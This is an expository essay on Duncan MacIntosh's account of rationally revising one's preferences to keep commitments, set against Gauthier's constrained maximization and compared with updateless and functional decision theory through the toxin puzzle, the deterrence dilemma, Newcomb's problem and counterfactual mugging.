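# Duncan MacIntosh on rationally changing one's preferences, compared with updateless and functional decision theory

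## Why can it pay to commit to an act that will not pay?

Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, has argued that a rational agent should sometimes change its preferences, because different ones would better serve those it has now. Most of his papers on this argument appeared between 1988 and 1993, and he returned to it in 2013 in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. The papers grew out of a long disagreement with the philosopher David Gauthier over a few puzzles in which an agent gains by committing to something it will later have good reason not to do. Puzzles of this kind later led AI researchers to updateless and functional decision theory, which change the rule for choosing but not the agent's preferences.

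The puzzles are a problem for the ordinary account of rational choice, which MacIntosh calls the received theory. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values its possible outcomes have for the agent, each multiplied by its probability. To maximize is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, according to the preferences one has when choosing. On the received theory, an act is rational if it maximizes, and an intention is rational if it is an intention to do such an act. The agent need not be selfish and may want things for itself, for other people, or, as MacIntosh puts it, "just for this and that".

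Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The agent compares its options while holding fixed whatever its act can no longer affect. MacIntosh's definition of maximizing is causal in this sense, since it counts the outcomes an action might cause.

### Four problems with one shape

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and neither choice affects the other. *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (MacIntosh 1991) uses payoffs of 4 for defecting against someone who cooperates, 3 each for joint cooperation, 2 each for joint defection and 1 for cooperating with a defector. Whatever the other person does, defecting yields one unit more (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so two maximizers get 2 each when they could have had 3.

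MacIntosh and Gauthier are concerned with a variant that has more steps, which MacIntosh (1991) describes in *Preference's Progress*. The agents first amend their characters, then inspect each other's, and then choose separately. A disposition, or settled tendency to choose in a certain way, can therefore influence the other agent before either chooses. An agent disposed to cooperate with exactly those who share the disposition will draw cooperation from them, and can still defect against everyone else. With a partner of the same kind, having the disposition yields 3 instead of 2, but acting on it once the partner has cooperated means taking 3 when defecting would yield 4.

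The deterrence dilemma, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1978, has higher stakes. The leader of a nuclear power wants only to minimize harm to everyone. An enemy who can detect a bluff will probably attack unless the leader really intends to retaliate. The best outcome is no attack, the next best is an attack that goes unanswered, and the worst is an attack followed by retaliation, which would kill more people and deter nobody afterwards. To use invented numbers, suppose an attack does 100 units of harm, retaliation adds another 50, and the intention to retaliate cuts the chance of attack from 90 per cent to 1 per cent. Without the intention, expected harm is 90. With it, and with retaliation certain to follow any attack, expected harm is 0.01 × 150, or 1.5. But if an attack does come, retaliating raises the total harm from 100 to 150.

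Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, removes the war and the other player's choices. As Gauthier tells it in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes then that you sincerely intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting damage. The scholar is very good at reading intentions. Whether you actually drink makes no difference to the money.

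Newcomb's problem involves a reliable predictor and two boxes. Box B contains $1,000. Box A contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only box A, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. In the standard form, the predictor has already made its prediction and either filled box A or left it empty before the agent starts to think. CDT then favours taking both boxes, because their contents are fixed and box B adds $1,000 either way. People who reason like this tend to leave with $1,000, while people who take only box A tend to leave with $1,000,000. Making a commitment at that point is no use, since nothing the agent now does to its character can put money in box A.

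MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, uses another form of Newcomb's problem, which he credits to Gauthier's paper "In the Neighborhood of the Newcomb-Predictor". In this form, the agent can change its character before it faces the predictor. Becoming a one-boxer then brings about the million, so even CDT favours the change. The difficulty comes later, when the agent faces a full box A and could still get another $1,000 by taking both boxes. The two forms are easy to confuse, but a solution to this one, which gives the agent advance warning, need not solve the standard one.

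| Problem | What being committed brings | What carrying it out costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, characters readable | 3 in place of 2 | 1 unit, since defecting would now give 4 |
| Deterrence dilemma | A much lower chance of attack | The harms of retaliation, on top of those of the attack |
| Toxin puzzle | $1,000,000 | A day's illness |
| Newcomb's problem, character open to change | $1,000,000 in box A | The $1,000 in box B |

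A maximizer cannot win the million dollars by intending to drink the toxin, collecting, and then not drinking it, because nobody can sincerely intend to do something while expecting to have conclusive reason not to do it. It knows tonight that in the morning it will have every reason to leave the toxin alone, so it cannot form the intention, and it loses the money by being rational. Deterrence differs from the other cases in how the person who follows through ends up. Someone who drinks the toxin is still far better off than someone who never made the commitment, but a leader who has to retaliate is worse off, because the threat has already failed. Gauthier eventually came to think this difference mattered a great deal.

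### Gauthier's two theories

Gauthier first answered, in a 1984 article on deterrence and the 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, that an agent should adopt the disposition whose adoption maximizes its utility. An act is then rational if it expresses that disposition, even when another act would have a higher payoff. Gauthier called such agents constrained maximizers, and called agents who maximize afresh in every choice straightforward maximizers. Constrained maximizers cooperate with one another and get 3 each. They also retaliate if attacked, so they face fewer attacks. Part of the appeal was moral, because if the Prisoner's Dilemma models agreements that people could exploit, Gauthier had shown that even self-interested people have reason to keep them. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* connects this with discussions of Newcomb's problem on LessWrong, where one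 contributor had started asking which decision theory gives the best results instead of which decision does so at the time. The post identifies that approach as Gauthier's.

Gauthier argued that the act of retaliating is rational, and not just the disposition to retaliate. He relied on the principle that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. Since he thought it rational to intend to retaliate, he concluded that retaliating must be rational too. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) comments that this sounds like arguing that something must be true because it would be to your advantage if it were. One could as easily start from the fact that retaliation does only harm and conclude that the intention was irrational. MacIntosh nonetheless accepts the principle for the sake of argument, to see whether Gauthier's theory achieves what Gauthier claims for it.

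By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about threats. *Assure and Threaten* opens with two farmers. My crops will ripen next week and yours in two weeks, and we each do better if we harvest together. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. I am about to retire to Florida, I have no reputation to protect, and I have no special feelings for you. Once you have helped me, helping you would only make me worse off. Yet even after helping you, I would be better off than if I had harvested alone. By Gauthier's test, an agent should carry out a commitment if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made the commitment. In that case, it should consider only acts compatible with the intention it sincerely formed.

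The toxin case passes Gauthier's test, because drinking the toxin and getting the million dollars leaves you better off than never having intended to drink. Gauthier points out that anyone would agree, for a million dollars, to spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in the mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. Deciding to drink it is better still, because it saves you the night on the couch. A leader's threat to retaliate fails the test, because carrying it out leaves the leader worse off than never having made it. A rational agent therefore cannot carry out the threat, and if it knows this, it cannot sincerely make the threat either. Gauthier admitted that this conclusion was "personally somewhat embarrassing", because he had defended deterrence more than once.

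The new test also rules out some friendly commitments. In one of Gauthier's examples, helping each other has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to me and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The gamble has an expected value of 6.4, so I would like to promise my help. But if I turn out to be unlucky, under the test I should break the promise. I can therefore sincerely offer help only on condition that my luck holds, and that offer is worth 8 to you, less than the 9 you would get by working alone. An unconditional promise would be worth 10 to you, but I cannot sincerely make it.

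Gauthier softened the result by making an exception for policies. A firm that retaliates against every competitor who cuts prices may lose money on one act of retaliation but still do better overall than a firm that never had the policy. In that case, it is rational to retaliate. The exception is little help to a leader facing a single nuclear standoff.

MacIntosh objects that the revision protects the agent from an unlikely disaster, having to carry out a failed threat, by exposing it to an almost certain one, an attack it could have deterred. By Gauthier's own standard, the best theory is the one that makes your life go best when you follow it, and expected utility then favours the 1984 theory. This seems right, but it doesn't yet show that either theory can make an agent keep its commitments.

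### The reversion problem

In his main objection, MacIntosh applies Gauthier's first theory a second time, after deterrence has failed. He distinguishes three moments in the deterrence case: t1 (before any attack), t2 (just after one, while the leader is deciding) and t3 (when the leader retaliates or holds back). At t1 the maximizing disposition is a retaliatory one, because having it lowers the chance of attack. By t2 it can no longer deter, and its only remaining effect would be to make the leader retaliate, so the maximizing disposition is now a peaceful one. If rational acts are those that express the maximizing disposition, the rational act at t3 is to hold back.

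The enemy can work out at t1 that the leader will have reason to cancel the threat. The threat therefore won't deter the enemy, and the leader gains nothing by adopting the disposition. The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma once the partner has chosen. This is the reversion problem, in which the reason for adopting a commitment becomes a reason to drop it once the commitment has influenced others. If Gauthier's constrained maximizers are free to reconsider, they act just as straightforward maximizers do.

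Mark Vorobej had published a parallel argument about deterrence in 1986, which MacIntosh credits. Vorobej accepts Gauthier's principle that if it is rational to intend an act, it is rational to do it, and infers that if an act is irrational to do, it is irrational to intend. After an attack, the maximizing disposition is not to retaliate, so retaliating is irrational, and so it was irrational to intend it. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992), MacIntosh says Gauthier would probably reply that the later disposition does not matter, because retaliation is rational if it expresses an intention whose adoption maximized utility at the time.

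Several attempts to block the reversion fail. Gauthier held that the agent had already weighed the chance of failure when it made the commitment, so weighing it again is double counting. MacIntosh answers that the calculation has changed, because deterrence was a possible effect of the disposition beforehand but no longer is. Another idea is to make the disposition irrevocable, like a doomsday machine in the leader's head. That would deter, and adopting it could well be rational. But the machine would then cause the retaliation, contrary to everything the leader now wants, and Gauthier needed retaliation to be a free and rational choice. MacIntosh compares the leader to a poisoner who chose to kill but has a change of heart after the victim has drunk the soup, and so is no longer choosing to kill.

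Perhaps, then, the agent should judge a disposition by its overall effects instead of its effects at a given moment. MacIntosh replies in *Preference's Progress* that "overall" can only mean from now on, and that what is best from now on changes once the other agent has acted.

MacIntosh extends the objection to Gauthier's 1994 theory, arguing that once my assurance has brought you to my field, it pays me to form the intention to stay at home. The objection is harder to sustain here, because the later theory tells the agent to disregard any act incompatible with an assurance it sincerely gave, provided it is still better off for having given it. Staying at home is such an act. To make the charge hold, MacIntosh has to ask what justifies the agent in keeping that restriction once it has served its purpose. Gauthier justified it on the ground that deliberating this way makes one's life go better,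 but after the harvest, dropping the restriction would make one's life go better still.

In correspondence that MacIntosh reports in a footnote, Gauthier replied that an agent whose commitments would revert doesn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know its commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but denies that this rescues the theory. A way of deliberating that made it rational to keep commitments would be useful, but its usefulness doesn't show that Gauthier has described one. Gauthier's agent chooses differently while wanting the same things as before. It still has those wants after the other side has moved, and it still judges its own way of choosing by them.

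Gauthier and MacIntosh disagree about whether an agent must reassess its way of deliberating when circumstances change. Gauthier can say that agents who reassess do worse by their own standards, which is true whenever others can predict what they will do. MacIntosh holds that there is no principled reason to favour the verdict reached at t1 over the one reached at t2, when the later verdict is closer to the act and takes account of everything that has happened since t1. If that is correct, a commitment can survive only if the agent no longer has the preferences that would undo it, and MacIntosh proposes that a rational agent would replace them.

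## How can it be rational to change what one wants?

A basic preference is a preference for something for its own sake. Philosophers who follow David Hume, as Gauthier does, generally hold that basic preferences are neither rational nor irrational, and that rationality only requires taking the means to satisfy them. MacIntosh starts from this view and draws the unusual conclusion that the best means to satisfying a basic preference is sometimes to replace it (preference revision).

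MacIntosh states the test in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*. A set of preferences P is rational only if the agent would not be more likely to satisfy P by having some other set, P∗. Let V(X, P) be the expected utility of having preferences X, with the outcomes valued according to P. Then P is rational only if V(P, P) ≥ V(P∗, P) for every P∗ the agent might have. Most preferences pass this test, because people who want something usually try to get it. Preferences can fail it in cases like deterrence and the toxin puzzle, where other people respond to what the agent wants.

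An agent whose preferences fail the test maximizes twice. It first adopts the P∗ with the highest V(P∗, P), the best choice by its current preferences. When it later acts, it picks the act with the highest expected utility by P∗, its preferences by then. It never acts against the preferences it has at the time, so MacIntosh can keep the received theory of rational action.

Changing preferences is also meant to escape the reversion problem. Gauthier's agent still judges its commitment by P after the other side has moved, but an agent that has changed to P∗ judges by P∗. For a leader who now prefers to retaliate, going back to P would mean not retaliating, which is worse by P∗. V(P∗, P∗) is therefore higher than V(P, P∗), and the leader has no reason to go back. In 2013 MacIntosh allowed that an agent should still abandon a commitment it made on false assumptions, and should change its preferences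 again if a new situation makes another set better by P∗. But the agent no longer has a reason to drop a commitment just because it has already influenced someone.

Theodore Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, doubts that anyone could rely on such an agent, because if people are free to change what they want, a cautious partner who has to move first will expect the worst and defect. Zenzinger was writing about MacIntosh's early papers and asked what rule would govern the changes. The test is such a rule, and under it a person who has come to value cooperating doesn't stop just because the partner has cooperated. But the partner still has to worry that something else might happen before the person acts and make a further change worthwhile.

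### A new reason for wanting something

Philosophers usually recognise three reasons for preferring something: it is objectively good, it is the kind of thing one already likes, or it is a means to something one already wants. MacIntosh (1992) adds a fourth reason, that preferring it might help bring about something one already wants. For example, someone who wants to reduce harm has a reason to want to retaliate, because wanting to retaliate reduces harm even though retaliating does not.

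The leader acquires this preference because it is useful, but it is a preference for retaliating for its own sake. If the leader wanted to retaliate only to deter attacks, the preference would lapse as soon as deterrence failed, and the enemy would know it.

MacIntosh argues that a person can satisfy a preference by getting rid of it, even though they will then no longer want the result. He compares this to life insurance, which people buy so that their families will be secure after they die, when they will no longer want anything. Maximizing expected utility means making it likely that the world will be as one now prefers, whether or not one is there to enjoy it.

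### The deterrence case in numbers

The leader's aversion to harm seems to be a reason against wanting to retaliate, because retaliation causes harm. MacIntosh weighs this against the benefit of deterrence. Retaliating would certainly cause 50 harms, so refraining is worth 50. Preferring to retaliate gives a 0.99 chance of preventing 100 harms and a 0.01 chance of an outcome with 100 harms. The manuscript gives the expected utility of having the preference as 97.9, but its figures give 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98.

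The slip does not change the result. A bigger problem is that the 50 measures what refraining saves once an attack has come, while the 98 measures a choice made before any attack. Counting expected harms from the beginning is clearer. If an attack followed by retaliation does 100 harms, and retaliation accounts for 50 of them, the attack alone does 50. Without the preference, the enemy is certain to attack and the leader will not retaliate, so the expected harm is 50. With the preference, there is a 1 per cent chance of 100 harms, so the expected harm is 1. By the leader's original preferences, changing is better by 49. It would remain better as long as the chance of attack after the change was below one half, the point at which the expected harm would also be 50.

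A preference for retaliating against every attacker would still be a poor choice. Suppose the enemy attacks, and the leader then learns that this enemy would have attacked no matter what the leader wanted. Retaliating would add 50 harms, and being ready to retaliate could not have prevented any. MacIntosh therefore says that the leader should come to prefer retaliating only against attackers whom the threat could have deterred. An attack doesn't prove that the enemy was impossible to deter, since deterrence only lowers the chance of attack. MacIntosh also stipulates that enemies cannot choose whether threats can deter them. He needs this condition because otherwise an enemy could avoid retaliation by making itself impossible to deter.

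New information can also cause trouble when making a choice has changed what someone prefers. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, the philosopher Joe Mintoff (2002) describes a driver who is indifferent between two routes to San Francisco, picks one, and as a result comes to prefer it. A new stretch of road then makes the other route slightly quicker. The driver would have chosen that route if the news had come earlier, and would lose nothing by switching, but stays on the slower road because of the added preference. Mintoff uses the example against the philosopher Howard Sobel's suggestion that decisions give us reasons because we value sticking to them.

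MacIntosh's leader could likewise learn, after an attack, that retaliating would do 10,000 harms instead of 50. Had the leader known this beforehand, the expected harm of having the preference to retaliate would have been 0.01 × 10,050, or 100.5, and adopting it would have been a mistake. MacIntosh can deal with this case because he lets an agent go back on a commitment that rested on a false assumption. But then the preference worth adopting includes an exception for any discovery that would have made it not worth adopting. The attack itself doesn't fall under this exception, because the leader had already counted the 1 per cent chance of it.

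### Changing as little as possible

In the toxin puzzle, MacIntosh thinks you should come to prefer drinking the toxin and then drink it, even with the million dollars already in your account. You needn't come to like nausea in general. Acting on your old preferences normally helps satisfy them, so you should keep acting in line with them wherever you can. MacIntosh calls this "the minimum mutilation required". You used to want to avoid all nausea, and now you make an exception for nausea you had to commit to in order to get a million dollars. Similarly, the leader still minimizes harm except when retaliating against an attacker whom the threat could have deterred.

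One objection is that this nausea has everything you hate about nausea elsewhere. MacIntosh agrees that the toxin will be just as unpleasant, but he distinguishes finding something unpleasant from preferring to avoid it. A religious self-flagellant, for example, may want pain because it is painful. He also argues that you now dislike nausea alone but like the package of an intention, a reward and nausea, which is consistent because the two packages are different. If someone offered you the deal again, you would drink again.

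This shows that the new preferences are consistent, but not that anything counts in favor of drinking. By morning you could have the money without the nausea, which is better by everything you cared about the day before. The only reason for wanting to drink is that wanting to was useful last night.

Howard Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, denies that this is a reason of the right sort. In Sobel's view, a preference is rational if it would eventually be stable while one reflected only on its object, and not on the consequences of having the preference. Someone could be sure that only people who don't want wealth ever get it, and still rationally want wealth for what it is and what it makes possible. Trying to stop wanting it might be sensible, but Sobel treats that as a separate question.

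MacIntosh considers a similar worry, that the usefulness of preferring something justifies only a wish to prefer it. He answers that in these unusual situations, an argument that preferring something is preferable is also an argument that the thing itself is preferable. But Sobel denies this, so the answer won't persuade anyone who agrees with Sobel. MacIntosh's test shows which preferences would be useful to have, but the main dispute is whether their usefulness makes them rational. That question also affects how MacIntosh thinks the change would come about.

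### Would the change happen by itself?

MacIntosh claims that a fully rational agent would need no technique for changing its preferences. Such an agent comes to believe that it is raining when it gets good evidence of rain, and it comes to want to do an act when it sees that the act would bring about something it wants. MacIntosh thinks its basic preferences would change just as directly once it saw that having different preferences would serve its current ones better. In the 2013 paper, he imagines people whose desires already work this way. They always act on the desires they have, and they might pity the rest of us for being unable to make believable threats and promises.

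MacIntosh accepts that believing something for money would be irrational, because beliefs ought to follow evidence. He says that no similar standard applies to basic preferences, so an agent can rationally change them because the change is useful. But Sobel's test is such a standard, and it doesn't depend on anything being objectively good.

In response to Sobel's suggestion that ideal agents could make irrevocable decisions, Mintoff points out that having only true beliefs would be very useful, but rationality doesn't require the ability to achieve this. Similarly, the advantages of automatic change don't show that rational agents must be capable of it. MacIntosh can reply that he starts from an obligation to change, and that a rational agent does whatever rationality requires. This reply is consistent, but automatic change then follows from his test and can't be used to support it.

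MacIntosh adds that an agent that can't change its preferences directly may be able to do so by taking a pill, undergoing conditioning or hypnotherapy, or "hanging out with the wrong or the right people". The agent then has to weigh the drawbacks of the treatment as well. In the deterrence example, treatment would be worthwhile if its drawbacks were less bad than 49 harms. People who can't change their preferences by any method have to take that into account when they plan. Someone who can't come to want the toxin would be foolish to sign a contract for a house while counting on the million dollars to pay for it.

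Most of MacIntosh's solution still works if only the fallback is available. The enemy sees a leader who really wants to retaliate, and it doesn't matter whether reasoning or a pill produced that desire.

### Corruption, bad faith and identity

In 1978, Kavka considered and rejected the idea of coming to prefer retaliation. As MacIntosh reports the argument, retaliation isn't worth wanting by a peaceful leader's standards, so the leader can't start to want it just by seeing that wanting it would help. The leader could rationally hand the decision to a machine, a more vengeful person or a modified future self. But Kavka thought that modifying oneself for this purpose meant arranging to be corrupted. The leader might acquire a tendency to act against their own preferences, a wish to retaliate that conflicts with their other preferences, or a whole new outlook in which retaliation is best.

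MacIntosh agrees that a leader becomes irrational if it acts against the balance of its preferences or adopts beliefs because they are convenient. He denies that a leader is irrational if it keeps its beliefs accurate and prefers retaliation all things considered. This leader acts on its preferences like any other maximizer. It could be judged to have gone wrong only by its old preferences, and by those preferences the change was the right choice.

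This answers the charge of irrationality better than the charge of corruption. By the leader's old preferences, acquiring the wish to retaliate was worth the risk, but retaliating is still the worst possible outcome. A person can sensibly risk becoming someone they would disapprove of, and their disapproval may still be correct. MacIntosh does allow for people whose strongest preference is never to corrupt their character. The change wouldn't best satisfy their preferences, so they have no reason to make it.

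Kavka, who refereed the 1992 paper, also asked why satisfying our preferences should matter to us if each is justified only because it helps satisfy an earlier one. MacIntosh replies that anyone who has a basic preference already cares about getting what they prefer. Someone born with a taste for chocolate needs no further reason to care about having some. The preference is reasonable unless having a different one would do more to satisfy it.

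The charge of bad faith is that someone who hates harm can't come to favour it without self-deception. But MacIntosh's leader still believes that retaliation is harmful, and just minds the harm less. The leader also has no reason to regret the decision, since the leader now judges it by retaliatory values. This is a fair reply to the charge of self-deception, though the lack of regret does little to reassure anyone who thinks the new values are bad.

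A more basic worry is that the leader doesn't survive the change. MacIntosh imagines that you are Christ and that an evil empire will attack your people unless you acquire the preferences of Dr. Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked. Your old and new preferences would have almost nothing in common. If people are their current preferences, you would cease to exist, and nothing that happened afterwards could satisfy any preference you had about your own life.

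MacIntosh answers that people are the kind of thing that changes for reasons. If you believe it will stay dry and later believe it is raining, the two beliefs are nothing alike, but you are still the same person because you changed your mind in response to evidence. Likewise, Christ remains the same person if he adopts Strangelove's values because his own values gave him reason to, but not if someone wipes his brain against his will and installs those values.

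The answer fits automatic change better than it fits the pill. A person who takes a pill has a reason for taking it, but the chemistry produces the new preference. MacIntosh contrasts rational change with involuntary brainwashing, and a pill taken voluntarily falls somewhere between the two. The leader in the deterrence case can perhaps ignore the problem, since the leader wants there to be less harm, whoever is around afterwards, but someone who wants the million dollars for themselves can't ignore it.

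### Does a fixed aim lead to contradiction?

In 2013 MacIntosh went further and argued that no theory can be true if it gives rational agents a permanent aim, X, such as bringing about good states of affairs or obeying universal moral laws. According to MacIntosh, such theories require agents to act to advance X and forbid them to intend, even conditionally, to act against X. But an act A might give an agent a conditional intention to act against X, where having the intention makes X more likely. For a peaceful leader, A might be a visit to a hypnotist who can make the leader intend to retaliate. Under the theory, the leader should do A because it advances X, and should not do A because it results in a forbidden intention. MacIntosh concludes that the theory contradicts itself, and that the only way out is for the aim to change in such cases.

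One possible reply is that some moral dilemmas have no solution, as some philosophers accept. MacIntosh answers that a theory that both requires and forbids A still gives no usable advice. He adds that the contradiction matters even when no hypnotist is available, since a true theory can't contradict itself even about a merely possible act. Another reply would be to show that acts like A are logically impossible. MacIntosh thinks trying this would be "heroic", though he reads Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) as coming close to trying. He had not yet answered Millgram's arguments against changing desires in this way, but wrote that he hoped to.

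The argument fails at an earlier step, because a rule can forbid having an intention without forbidding acts that cause one to have it. Believing something without evidence is irrational, but it could be sensible to accept a million dollars to take a pill that causes such a belief. Kavka had already made much the same point about deterrence, where it may be rational to arrange to become irrational. MacIntosh himself allows a leader to arm a doomsday machine even where choosing to retaliate would be irrational. To get a contradiction, he needs the further premise that making oneself irrational is always irrational, which a defender of a fixed aim can reject.

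That premise would also create a problem for MacIntosh's own theory. Suppose the million dollars in the toxin puzzle went only to people who intend to drink while still preferring, on balance, not to. Changing your preferences can't win this prize, but a hypnotist might be able to give you the intention. Seeing the hypnotist would maximize, yet MacIntosh holds that it is rational to intend an act only if it maximizes. He could reply that nobody can intend to do what they prefer on balance not to do, but then he too would be relying on a claim of impossibility.

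He also considers an aim with a built-in restriction, such as minimizing harm but never by intending to cause it. He imagines a demon who will make you violate this aim immediately unless you form a conditional intention to violate it later. MacIntosh says that you have a duty to comply with the aim as often as possible, and so must form the intention. But people who accept such restrictions commonly deny that you may break them now to break them less often overall.

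The 2013 argument therefore doesn't show that a rational agent's aims must change, and there may be other ways to keep a commitment. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier, in a 1988 reply to critics, insisted that constrained maximization was different from preference revision and didn't need it. Mintoff (2000), in *Is Rational and Voluntary Constraint Possible?*, responds to a dilemma MacIntosh had posed for Gauthier: if agents can revoke a disposition, acting on it won't be rational when the time comes, and if they can't, acting on it won't be voluntary. Mintoff argues that, on the right account of intention, an agent can be bound both rationally and voluntarily.

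In an example from Mintoff's later paper, someone pays you thirty dollars now to mow their lawn while they are away for ten weeks. Few people would call you irrational for mowing it because you said you would, and it doesn't seem that you must first have come to love mowing. Mintoff suggests that the intention may itself be a reason to mow. MacIntosh would ask why you should keep the intention once you have the money and the owner has gone, when you would be better off without it, judging by everything you still want.

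## Do updateless and functional decision theory reach the same choices?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) make an agent keep its commitments by changing what it compares when it chooses, rather than by changing its preferences. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) lists Gauthier's "Assure and Threaten" among works with similar ideas, and MacIntosh's 2013 paper criticizes the same article. But *Functional Decision Theory* doesn't cite MacIntosh, and MacIntosh's paper doesn't mention UDT, which was four years old by then, so any comparison has to work from the theories' rules.

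### Choosing an output

Wei Dai first described UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on LessWrong. Dai treats an agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and returns an output Y. The agent considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X wherever S or an equivalent program runs, including inside a predictor.

For each possible output Y, the agent estimates what would happen if S returned Y. It considers several worlds, since it may not know which one it is in. It then returns the Y that maximizes Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), where E is a possible history of all these worlds, P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S returns Y, and U(E) is the value of E to the agent. The theory is called updateless because the agent doesn't first rule out the worlds that conflict with what it has observed.

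This matters in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, a CDT agent keeps its money, since paying can't change the toss.

In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. If it would pay on heads, and the predictor is accurate, it ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it has $100 either way. A UDT agent therefore pays, even though it knows the coin landed heads. The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate, because paying costs only $50 on average and is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the predictor expects payment by more than one percentage point.

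Dai later revised the rule so that the agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation it might meet. As McAllister explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input. It picks the best mapping and looks up the output when an input arrives.

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed FDT along similar lines. An FDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Their rules for CDT and FDT differ in what the agent imagines changing:

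- CDT: choose the a that maximizes E[V | do(act = a), x]
- FDT: choose the a that maximizes E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is its beliefs, and G is a map of what depends on what. The "do" means setting something to a value and letting everything that depends on it change. Under CDT only the effects of the act change, while under FDT accurate predictions of the act change as well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators doing the same sum, where it makes little sense to imagine one's answer changing while the other's stays the same.

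In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, an FDT agent values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. It therefore takes one box, even if the boxes are transparent and it can see the million. A CDT agent would take both. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, as UDT does, but they leave it aside because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

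MacIntosh's agent changes its preferences but still evaluates acts, while UDT and FDT agents evaluate an output or a policy. In the deterrence dilemma, if the enemy can predict the leader well, all three theories lead to retaliation after a failed threat. MacIntosh's leader retaliates because it now wants to. A UDT or FDT leader still hates retaliating, but does it because being a leader who would retaliate cuts expected harm from 90 to 1.5 in the invented numbers used earlier.

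### Where the choices differ

| Problem | MacIntosh's agent | UDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a chance to change first | Comes to prefer one box and takes it | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Newcomb's problem, met after the prediction | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy that observes nothing | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
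| Counterfactual mugging, met after the coin lands heads | Keeps the $100 | Pays | Pays |

MacIntosh (1993) answers the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can change its preferences first. The other answers in his column are inferences from his test, under which an agent should change its preferences only if having different ones is more likely to *cause* what it now wants. FDT's answer to counterfactual mugging is also an inference, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss the problem. It rests on their rule, under which what the predictor does after tails depends on the agent's output for heads.

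If an agent meets Newcomb's problem after the prediction, changing its preferences cannot affect that prediction. If the chance that the box is full is p, keeping its preferences is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, and changing them is worth $1,000 less. The agent's preferences pass MacIntosh's test, so it keeps them and takes both boxes.

The copy case has the same result. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two agents who know they reason identically choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An FDT agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. MacIntosh's agent may be certain that its copy will come to value cooperation if the agent does, but its own change wouldn't cause the copy's and would only cost it $1,000, whatever the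 copy did. The agent and its copy therefore keep their preferences and defect. If the agent had learned of the dilemma before it was copied, changing its preference would have worked, because the copy would have inherited the new one.

Two people may fail to cooperate even if joint cooperation is what both want most. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh imagines that they know each other's preferences but choose in secret. Each values joint cooperation at 40, defecting alone at 30, joint defection at 20 and cooperating alone at 10. If each gives the other an even chance of cooperating, both options are worth 25, so their preferences favor neither. MacIntosh has them also acquire a preference for the act of cooperating with people who have matching preferences. Two FDT agents who know that they reason identically don't need this extra preference, because they compare only joint cooperation,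 worth 40, with joint defection, worth 20.

In counterfactual mugging, too, what MacIntosh's agent does depends on when it learns of the game. If it learns only after the coin has landed heads, it won't pay, because coming to prefer paying would only cost it $100. If it had known before the predictor examined it, it would have changed its preferences and paid. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the same pattern in CDT agents, which refuse to pay when they meet the problem but would see the value of agreeing beforehand.

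### Is it enough to change in advance?

MacIntosh's agent therefore behaves much like a CDT agent that modifies itself in advance. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way. MacIntosh's agent changes its preferences instead of its decision rule, but this change also applies only to predictions that nobody has made yet.

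Yudkowsky and Soares object that precommitment takes foresight and planning, and sometimes money. An FDT agent doesn't need any of these, because it acts as it would have committed itself to act. MacIntosh's agent may avoid the expense, since he thinks its preferences would change automatically. It could also need less foresight if it adopted a general preference that covers every predictor it might meet later. But its new preferences can't affect predictions or copies that someone made before the change.

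They also argue that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use, which CDT doesn't do if it advises agents to abandon it. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and think it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. MacIntosh has a better answer, because his agent changes its preferences without abandoning its rule. But his agent still fails to get the million dollars when it has no warning.

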